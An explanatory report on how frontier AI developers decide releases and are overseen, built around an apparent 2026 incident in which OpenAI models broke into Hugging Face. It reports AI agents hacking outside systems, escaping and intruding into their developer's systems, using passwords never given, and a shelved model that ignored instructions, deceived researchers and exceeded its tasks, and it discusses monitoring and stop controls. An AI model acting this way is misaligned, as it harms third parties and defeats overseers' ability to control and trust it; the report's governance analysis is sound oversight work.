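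Resilience strengthens OpenAI's argument that gradual releases help society adapt. But outsiders can prepare only for abilities they know about, and the main model that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer that wants credit for giving society time to adapt would also have to tell people what its unreleased models can do. Resilience is also expensive, and hospitals and companies that had no say in how the models were tested would pay much of the cost. For some dangers, such as a new disease with no vaccine, good defences may take years to build.

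### What delay costs

Nuclear power also shows the danger of too much caution. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, because the alternative was usually to burn coal or gas. If safety rules had stopped countries from building those reactors, many more people would have died, though no one could have identified which deaths were due to the rules. Delaying AI that would help doctors diagnose diseases or scientists find new medicines could cause deaths in the same way.

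Delay is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the benefits it postpones. Suppose a new model would bring society $10 billion of benefits a month, so that a six-month delay costs $60 billion. In the example above, a third-generation failure would cost $100 billion and has a 10% chance of happening. Even if the delay removed the danger completely, it would save only $10 billion on average, so the company should go ahead. A fourth-generation failure would cost $1 trillion, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of failure from 10% to below 4%. For a catastrophe that cost $100 trillion, reducing the chance by 0.06 percentage points would be enough.

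The calculation assumes that the company uses the six months well. Waiting alone would not make anything safer, and a competitor might release a similar model in the meantime. Executives may also give the benefits too much weight because they are easier to estimate than the effect of the extra work on the chance of a catastrophe.

Robinson's two remedies would therefore cause very different delays. Independent alarms and written test procedures might delay a project by days or weeks, a small setback compared with another incident like Hugging Face. By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past activity, according to Bot Mutiny. Waiting for a new science of alignment could take years, and nobody knows how long. The case for waiting that long depends on whether the next generation of models could cause an unrecoverable failure.

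## Who inside an AI developer can stop a model?

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he appoints decides whether to release a model. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group examines the test results and recommends what to do. Under the company's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), this group cannot "filibuster", so executives can act without its agreement or even participation. The executives also appoint its members and chair. The board can reverse the executives' decision.

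A chief executive has to satisfy investors as well as judge whether a model is safe enough. Several proposals would give part of that judgement to people with less to gain from a launch:

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety team with its own reporting line** | The head of safety, who can delay a release | Test results and incident records | The board, but not the managers responsible for the launch |
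| **Internal audit** | Auditors choose what to examine, but cannot block a release | Any of the company's records or staff | Nobody can stop their report from reaching the board |
| **Board risk committee** | Independent directors | Reports from executives, the safety team and the auditors | The full board |
| **Safety case** | Reviewers outside the launch team accept or reject it | A written argument from the launch team | The board's risk committee |
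| **Premortem** | Nobody, because it only informs the other decisions | Staff's ideas about how the release could go wrong | Not applicable |

### Builders, overseers and auditors

Many banks and other large companies organise such bodies according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, revised in 2020. The first line is the people who build and sell a product, and they manage its risks. The second line is specialists in safety, risk or compliance, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal auditors, who check the work of both groups and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

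Auditors at an AI developer would check whether the safety team had run its tests, whether anyone had read the results, and whether the documented safeguards were in place. They would not repeat the tests themselves. If an auditor at OpenAI had asked in June 2026 for a list of tests running without chain-of-thought monitoring, the list should have included the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

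In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett argued that internal auditors could find safety practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and hear from whistleblowers. He also acknowledged that audits slow a company down, that executives can win auditors over, and that auditors can miss problems. The last weakness is serious in AI because most people who could judge a safety test of a frontier model already work for the developers.

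British banks had adopted the three lines model before many of their worst failures. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that it had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", because staff in risk and audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue.

A safety team has more status if its head doesn't work for the people launching the product. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving such a team authority to halt a release without being overridden by managers under pressure to ship. The US Navy divides authority similarly for its submarines. But a team outside a project may hear about problems late, so some safety staff need to work alongside the researchers, while someone outside the project decides their pay and promotion.

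Directors need their own source of information too. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety until after the second 737 MAX crash. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 a Delaware judge let their case go ahead, partly because the board had apparently not discussed safety regularly. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Like Boeing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are Delaware companies, so their directors also have a legal duty to monitor the most important safety risks. But the duty requires only an honest effort to monitor, so directors can fulfil it and still approve a dangerous model.

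### Making the launch team prove its case

In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 men. Britain responded by requiring every offshore operator to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence that an installation is safe enough to run. An AI developer might argue in a safety case that its agent cannot reach a customer's other computer systems. If the evidence is too weak, the company does not release the agent. Without a safety case, the launch may go ahead unless somebody can prove that the agent is dangerous.

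*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the standard numerical. A developer would state how much risk it will accept, for instance no more than a 10% chance per year that its model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It would then work out which test scores indicate that level of danger, and how well its safeguards must perform once a model reaches those scores. If the safeguards fell short, development would stop until they improved. The developer could do most of this work before training ended, which would reduce launch delays.

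The 10% figure is only an illustration, but it shows how far AI is from aviation, where American rules require catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Nobody can yet estimate the danger from an AI model with similar precision. But stating a limit in advance would make it harder for executives to decide, after seeing a bad result, that it was acceptable.

A safety case can also become paperwork for a decision that people have already made. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the company had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown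 for decades.

Imagining a failure in advance may expose what a safety case leaves out. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, team members assume that their project has failed badly, and each writes down why. Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI developers do this before a release and trace the decisions that could lead to a disaster. People may find it easier to mention a worry when the exercise requires it, but little evidence shows whether premortems prevent accidents.

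OpenAI's 2023 framework recommended safety drills at least once a year, but in 2025 the company gave them a lower priority, preferring to have people continuously try to break its safeguards. These attempts show whether a safeguard works, but a drill can also show whether staff know who may stop a test, which seems to have been unclear at OpenAI in June 2026.

### One release decision

Suppose a developer has all these bodies and plans to release a new agent on 1 October. Before training began, the developer set a limit on how often the agent could use passwords nobody had given it: fewer than one task in 10,000.

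In August the launch team submits its safety case. The safety team tests the agent on 400 tasks, and in three of them it uses passwords it was never given. At that rate, an agent doing a million tasks a day would do this 7,500 times a day. The head of product replies that a monitor will catch 90% of these incidents, and that a rival is about to launch. The monitor would still miss 750 incidents a day, more than seven times the limit, so the head of safety rejects the safety case.

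An internal auditor then finds that the 90% figure came from tests on last year's model. In a premortem, an engineer points out that customers often leave administrators' passwords where the agent can find them. The chief executive appeals to the board's risk committee, which reads the safety case, the rejection and the audit report, and refuses the October date.

The launch team retrains the agent and blocks its access to stored passwords. The team needs about 30,000 test tasks in a row without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the agent now meets the limit. The team finishes them in mid-November, and the company releases the agent six weeks late.

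The process could have failed at several points. If the safety team had tried only 100 tasks, it would have had a 47% chance of seeing no violations. The directors might have been friends of the chief executive, or too dependent on him for information. But to launch on time, the chief executive would have had to persuade or replace people who had already objected in writing.

At OpenAI, the chief executive could have launched on 1 October despite these results, unless the board intervened.

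A release decision also comes too late if a model causes harm during a test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework covers some internal uses of models, but its strictest development rules apply only to models rated Critical, its highest level of danger. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the break-in, one level lower. A developer would therefore need a safety case before starting a dangerous test, and another before restarting it after something went wrong.

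### What the developers' boards and trusts can do

Google DeepMind comes closest to using safety cases. Under the 2025 versions of its safety framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability can become generally available only after an internal governance body judges its safety case adequate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, requires a written justification for accepting a model's remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the final judgement to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, a post one of its co-founders has held.

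In all three companies, then, the first decision rests with executives or people who work for them. Their boards, trusts and committees have different powers:

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group** | Executives | Recommend a delay or more safeguards | Executives can ignore it |
| **OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee** | The foundation's board | Halt a release | It depends on the company for information |
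| **Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust** | The existing trustees | Elect and remove directors | It cannot block a particular model |
| **Google DeepMind's safety councils** | Google | Accept or reject a safety case | Their members work for the company |

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors.

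Delaware's attorney general accepted the change on two important conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own standards. On paper, this is the strongest power anyone outside management has over an individual model at any of the three companies. Its value depends on how independent the foundation is of the company. When the new structure took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, though the committee's chair did not.

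OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed that a board's legal power can be very hard to use. On 17 November, the non-profit board, which then controlled the company directly, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees were about to sell shares at a high price, so the crisis threatened their own finances as well as the company's. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

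Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. To stop a launch, the trustees would need those directors to overrule the chief executive, or would have to replace them with directors who would. That might take longer than the few weeks before a release. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

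Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it easier for shareholders to enforce its public purpose in court. Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue directors for failing to balance that purpose with the interests of shareholders and others the company affects. In a private company, they need 2% of the shares to sue, worth $35 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Such a suit would still be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no conflict of interest. Members of the public who would suffer from an accident cannot sue on these grounds unless they own enough shares.

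The listing also exposes Anthropic to lawsuits from investors if it misleads them about its safety work. American law requires Anthropic, as a listed company, to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee's legal job is to oversee the accounts, but Anthropic could ask it to oversee safety tests in the same way.

Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or foundation. It belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of the shareholders' votes. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and that Google had refused.

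### When a company changes its own rules

A developer can avoid stopping a model by changing the rule that would require it to stop. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's new framework dropped that category and let the company reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

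Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous model is available elsewhere, its own precautions do less to protect the world.

One problem with this reasoning is that several small increases in risk can add up to a large one. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5% a year, and five developers each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards, each can call its contribution small while the total rises to 7.5%. Another problem is that the reasoning applies mainly to misuse. A criminal who can already get help from one model gains less from a second, but an agent escaping from one company doesn't make an escape from another any less harmful.

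Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The revised policy commits it to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public risk reports, published safety goals, and outside review in some cases.

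Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company said that if the most careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that no single company could achieve some of the security its old policy called for, and that governments had done less than it had hoped.

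The test that Barkett and colleagues propose for telling learning from drift is whether such revisions follow safety findings or competitors' moves. They also expect drift to make the rules more permissive and clauses about competitors more entrenched. A selection of revisions gives a mixed result:

| Revision | What became looser | What became stricter | Events around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
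| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Competitor clause, and fewer safety drills | Closer tracking of AI that improves itself | OpenAI launched its o3 model the next day |
| **Anthropic, May 2025** | Protection against theft by some insiders | None of note | Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that protection, launched eight days later |
| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | None of note | Safety cases for some large internal uses, and more attention to models resisting control | New research on misaligned models |
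| **Anthropic, February 2026** | The promise to pause | Public risk reports and outside review | A $30 billion investment round, and a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses |
| **OpenAI, August 2026** | None of note | Monitoring, isolation and evidence of alignment | The Hugging Face break-in |

The spread of competitor clauses is the best evidence of drift. Anthropic adopted one in October 2024, Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its own measures might depend on what others did, and OpenAI followed in April. No safety finding can explain these clauses, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own model safer. By contrast, a safety failure clearly prompted OpenAI's changes in August 2026, though it took a serious one.

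Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is harder to classify. Its point about unreliable tests is a safety finding, but that alone would justify more caution rather than a weaker promise, so the case for the change rests on the argument about competitors. Anthropic made that argument openly, whereas the people in Vaughan's account of NASA did not notice how far their standards had moved. The revision therefore looks more like a deliberate calculation than the normalisation of deviance. Anthropic can also reasonably say that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one it expects to break.

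Dates alone can't settle the question, because rivals release new models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a release. A better test would be to count all the revisions and check whether those that loosen the rules come sooner after rivals' releases than expected by chance.

### The August pause

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced tighter isolation and monitoring, and a pause in any work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

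On 18 August the company added that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

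OpenAI's internal rules had some influence. OpenAI had defined the Critical level long before Astra reached it, and its framework required stronger safeguards during development, even though no customer had used the model. But the framework only requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording doesn't clearly require those safeguards to be working before development resumes.

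OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it was still promising an update. In early September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity risk, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Outside attention probably mattered more than the framework. OpenAI stopped its tests in early July, before outsiders knew of the problem, and resumed them within days. After it had to admit that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it accepted a much longer and more expensive interruption under the same framework. By then it faced questions from Congress and a subpoena from Alabama.

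This comparison is imperfect because the damage was greater the second time and OpenAI's leaders knew much more about the cause. Even without outside critics, an honest company might have responded more strongly to the worse incident. But OpenAI learned how serious the problem was partly because another company had detected the attack, so its response depended on outsiders even if it never worried about its reputation.

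### The release OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more persistent in completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

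This is better evidence for internal controls than the August pause. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, its researchers raised concerns, and the company held the model back before any customer had used it. The 2025 framework had already listed lying to users and trying to escape from a container as evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions. OpenAI also gave up a product that people expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

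However, OpenAI lost less than it might seem, because it still had new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A stronger test would be a company withholding its only competitive model for many months while a rival took its customers.

OpenAI may also have had other motives. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a day before the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about monitoring. But the Wall Street Journal broke the news, so OpenAI may not have chosen the date. The decision came from inside the company, though outsiders probably influenced it indirectly, because OpenAI had begun demanding stronger evidence of alignment only after the Hugging Face break-in.

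Since then, OpenAI has added a central system that, together with the 30-minute rule for serious alerts, makes its tests much easier to stop. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop, and the models also stop if the system itself fails. In July, OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests.

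OpenAI's executives have the final word on releases and can change the standards a model must meet. They could give up some of that power by letting the head of safety block a launch unless the foundation's committee approved it. The committee already has the legal authority to halt a release, so OpenAI could make this change without redesigning the company.

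## What outside checks would make a developer keep its promises?

Executives who can overrule a safety team can often also rewrite the company's safety promises. People outside the company can make it harder to do either. Legislators can turn promises into legal duties, and auditors can check whether the company fulfills them. After an accident, investigators can establish what went wrong, and courts and insurers can make carelessness expensive.

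### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how managers ensure that staff carry it out, and a company that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

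The European Union's AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply, but Meta refused. The code covers a company's internal organisation in more detail than the state laws do. Signatories must assign people to manage each serious risk, monitor it and check the work for the board, much as in the three lines model, and must give those people enough staff and money.

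| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **EU AI Act and code** | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

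In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, and OpenAI about every 13. A fine of that size would not deter either company from launching a product early, but the European maximum of 3% of annual revenue might. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate for a year.

The state laws can still affect a launch decision. A head of safety who objects to skipping a test can tell the chief executive that going ahead would break the law, which is a stronger argument than that it would break company policy. But these laws mostly enforce whatever the company has promised. SB 53 could punish a developer that secretly broke a promise to pause training, but not one that openly withdrew the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less.

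The laws differ on models that a company uses only internally. California requires large developers to cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. But if nobody is injured, developers generally have to report an incident only when a model deceives them to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's staff would probably not have had to report the message board they saw in May 2026.

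European duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, and the AI Act exempts earlier research and testing. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, so OpenAI might have had to report that model's part in the attack.

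These laws mostly require documents that careful developers already publish, which weakens the objection companies often make that such rules burden careful developers while others race ahead. The objection would be much stronger against a law that imposed long delays on some companies but not their rivals. The revenue threshold leaves a gap, since a well-funded company that sells nothing could train a dangerous model without reaching it. State officials would also struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no American offices.

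### Auditors who can see confidential records

The public can read a framework but can't tell whether a company follows it. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits begin in 2028.

Congress has moved more slowly. In July, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act, which would also introduce audits. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills, including one with outside audits, had reached the House floor.

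Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out how such audits could work. Their auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
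|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Limited** | Weeks to a few months | One system, and a few internal documents about it | Undisclosed models, and staff who ignore written policy | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| **2. Moderate** | Several months or more | Key systems, test logs, decision records and staff from several departments | Problems in anything they did not sample, and deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
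| **3. High** | Several years | Every model, and any process or decision they choose | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| **4. Very high** | Continuous | All of this, plus computing hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level could be achieved immediately, and they recommended the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels need technology that does not yet exist, such as reliable ways to prove that a company has not trained a model in secret.

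A level 1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 would probably have missed the danger at OpenAI, because the main model in the break-in was a research prototype. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which auditors are right about the part they examined but wrong about the company. Level 2 auditors would have had a better chance, because they interview staff and read about past incidents. They might have heard about the message board and told the board of directors before the tests restarted on 7 July. But an audit that takes months could easily have finished too late.

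An auditor who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, much like the Boeing employees who certified their employer's aircraft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want lead auditors to own no shares in the developer and audit fees not to depend on the findings. At level 3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

They also want audit firms to avoid relying on any single client. Financial auditors often limit each client to 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An AI audit firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each, so it would need a lot of other business to stay below either limit.

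Expertise is scarce too, and many people who could do this work hold shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let them work as specialists under an independent lead auditor, and would also train academics to do the work. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from an audit requirement.

Auditors might also complete their checklists without noticing the real dangers. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI, which could have a second team repeat an audit and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of its directors would come from outside both industries to prevent AI companies or auditors from gaining undue influence over it.

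Audit fees are small for a company like Anthropic, since a level 2 audit might cost about as much as California's maximum fine. Staff time, delays and the risk of leaks would probably be a bigger burden. If audits are voluntary, careful developers take on these burdens and reckless ones avoid them, so Brundage and colleagues want the whole industry to take part. They suggest that governments start by requiring audits of the AI services they buy.

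### Investigators who do not need permission

Three outside researchers examined the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's invitation. They spent six days at the company over three visits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The NTSB, which investigated Uber's fatal crash and Boeing's lost door plug, has much stronger powers under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*:

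| | NTSB | Outside inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The NTSB decides what bears on the accident | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on seven questions |
| **Evidence** | Investigators can enter the site, inspect related records and demand design data from manufacturers | Researchers could ask for data |
| **If the company refuses** | The NTSB can ask a court to enforce a subpoena | The researchers had no legal remedy |
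| **Tests** | Only the NTSB decides who runs them and how | The researchers could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away |
| **Publication** | The NTSB can publish even trade secrets if health or safety requires it | OpenAI could remove any confidential information |

The researchers covered only 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first sighting of the message board in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned reforms. They could therefore explain a good deal about what the agents did, but not why staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart.

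METR disclosed other weaknesses. The researchers had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse them. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this had affected some of its judgements about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

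OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting researchers when it did not have to, and for bringing them back twice to give them more data, which changed their understanding considerably. Apart from the gaps that METR marked in its report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the company that let its models escape also chose the investigators and what they saw. In a letter to OpenAI, Rep. Casar's office objected to "hand-picked investigators" and "supervised access".

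In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal body modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that no agency had both the legal mandate and the expertise to investigate the break-in. The body could compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. To reassure companies, their proposal would limit investigations to incidents that met clear conditions and give some confidential information legal protection.

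Such a body could change how a company behaves before an accident. Staff who dismiss an alarm would know that an investigator might later read their notes. American law also bars the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes. And because the NTSB is independent of the FAA, it can criticise the regulator as well as the company, which helps if the regulator has become too close to the industry.

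An AI developer may release several more models before a thorough accident investigation is finished. The National Transportation Safety Board took about a year to investigate the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. But it issued urgent recommendations within about two months, and an AI investigator could do the same.

The NTSB can't force anyone to follow its advice. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation can reject a recommendation but must give reasons within 90 days. The NTSB had long urged the FAA, including after a 2019 collision in Alaska, to require equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair testified that the equipment would have prevented the Washington crash, and the FAA had still not required it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies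 Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

The United States had a weaker version of such a body for computer security. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, blamed an inadequate security culture at Microsoft for a Chinese intrusion into government email accounts. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. But the board could not compel evidence, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025. A bipartisan bill in November 2026 proposed a new review board for both cybersecurity and AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

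### When insurers make companies safer

A company can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance could make up for this limit, because an insurer with more money at stake can charge careless companies more. But insurance can also make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Imagine a start-up worth $1 billion whose model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. A precaution costing $10 million a year would halve that chance. Without insurance, the precaution would save the owners only $1 million a year on average, so they would refuse it. If the law required full insurance at a premium equal to the expected damage, the precaution would cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million a year, so the start-up would take it. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the precaution was in place, the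 premium would stay the same, and the start-up would have even less reason to take the precaution than it had without insurance.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm overall only if two conditions hold. First, something must already make companies too careless, such as limited assets, a race with competitors or overconfident founders. Second, insurers must be able to overcome moral hazard by inspecting the company, leaving it to pay part of any loss, basing its premium on its risk, or refusing to cover it. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers already punish companies for many of the smaller failures that affect them.

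Frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because developers are racing each other, rivals can benefit from safety research they did not pay for, and one company's disaster would damage every developer's reputation. It does not yet meet the second, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, the models change every few months, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. In other industries, insurers competing for customers have sometimes charged too little, or encouraged companies to treat safety as a checklist and hide information that could help someone sue them.

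Trout therefore thinks the market will not solve the problem unless governments intervene. He favours a narrow requirement that developers insure against catastrophes, with a single specialised insurer covering the few major developers. Ideally, those developers would own the insurer as a mutual. A developer could not satisfy the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though the company did not fund the research.

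A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. But the owners could agree to hold one another to lax standards, and developers might refuse to show their tests to an insurer that their competitors partly own.

Trout also found that insurance works best when the developer must pay for an accident even if it was not negligent. The insurer's losses then depend on how much harm its customers cause rather than on how well their lawyers argue. Staff may also avoid writing down worries that could later appear in court in a negligence lawsuit, and this rule would reduce that problem.

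No insurer could cover the worst AI accidents. Reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. An accident that did $10 trillion of damage would bankrupt both the developer and its insurer.
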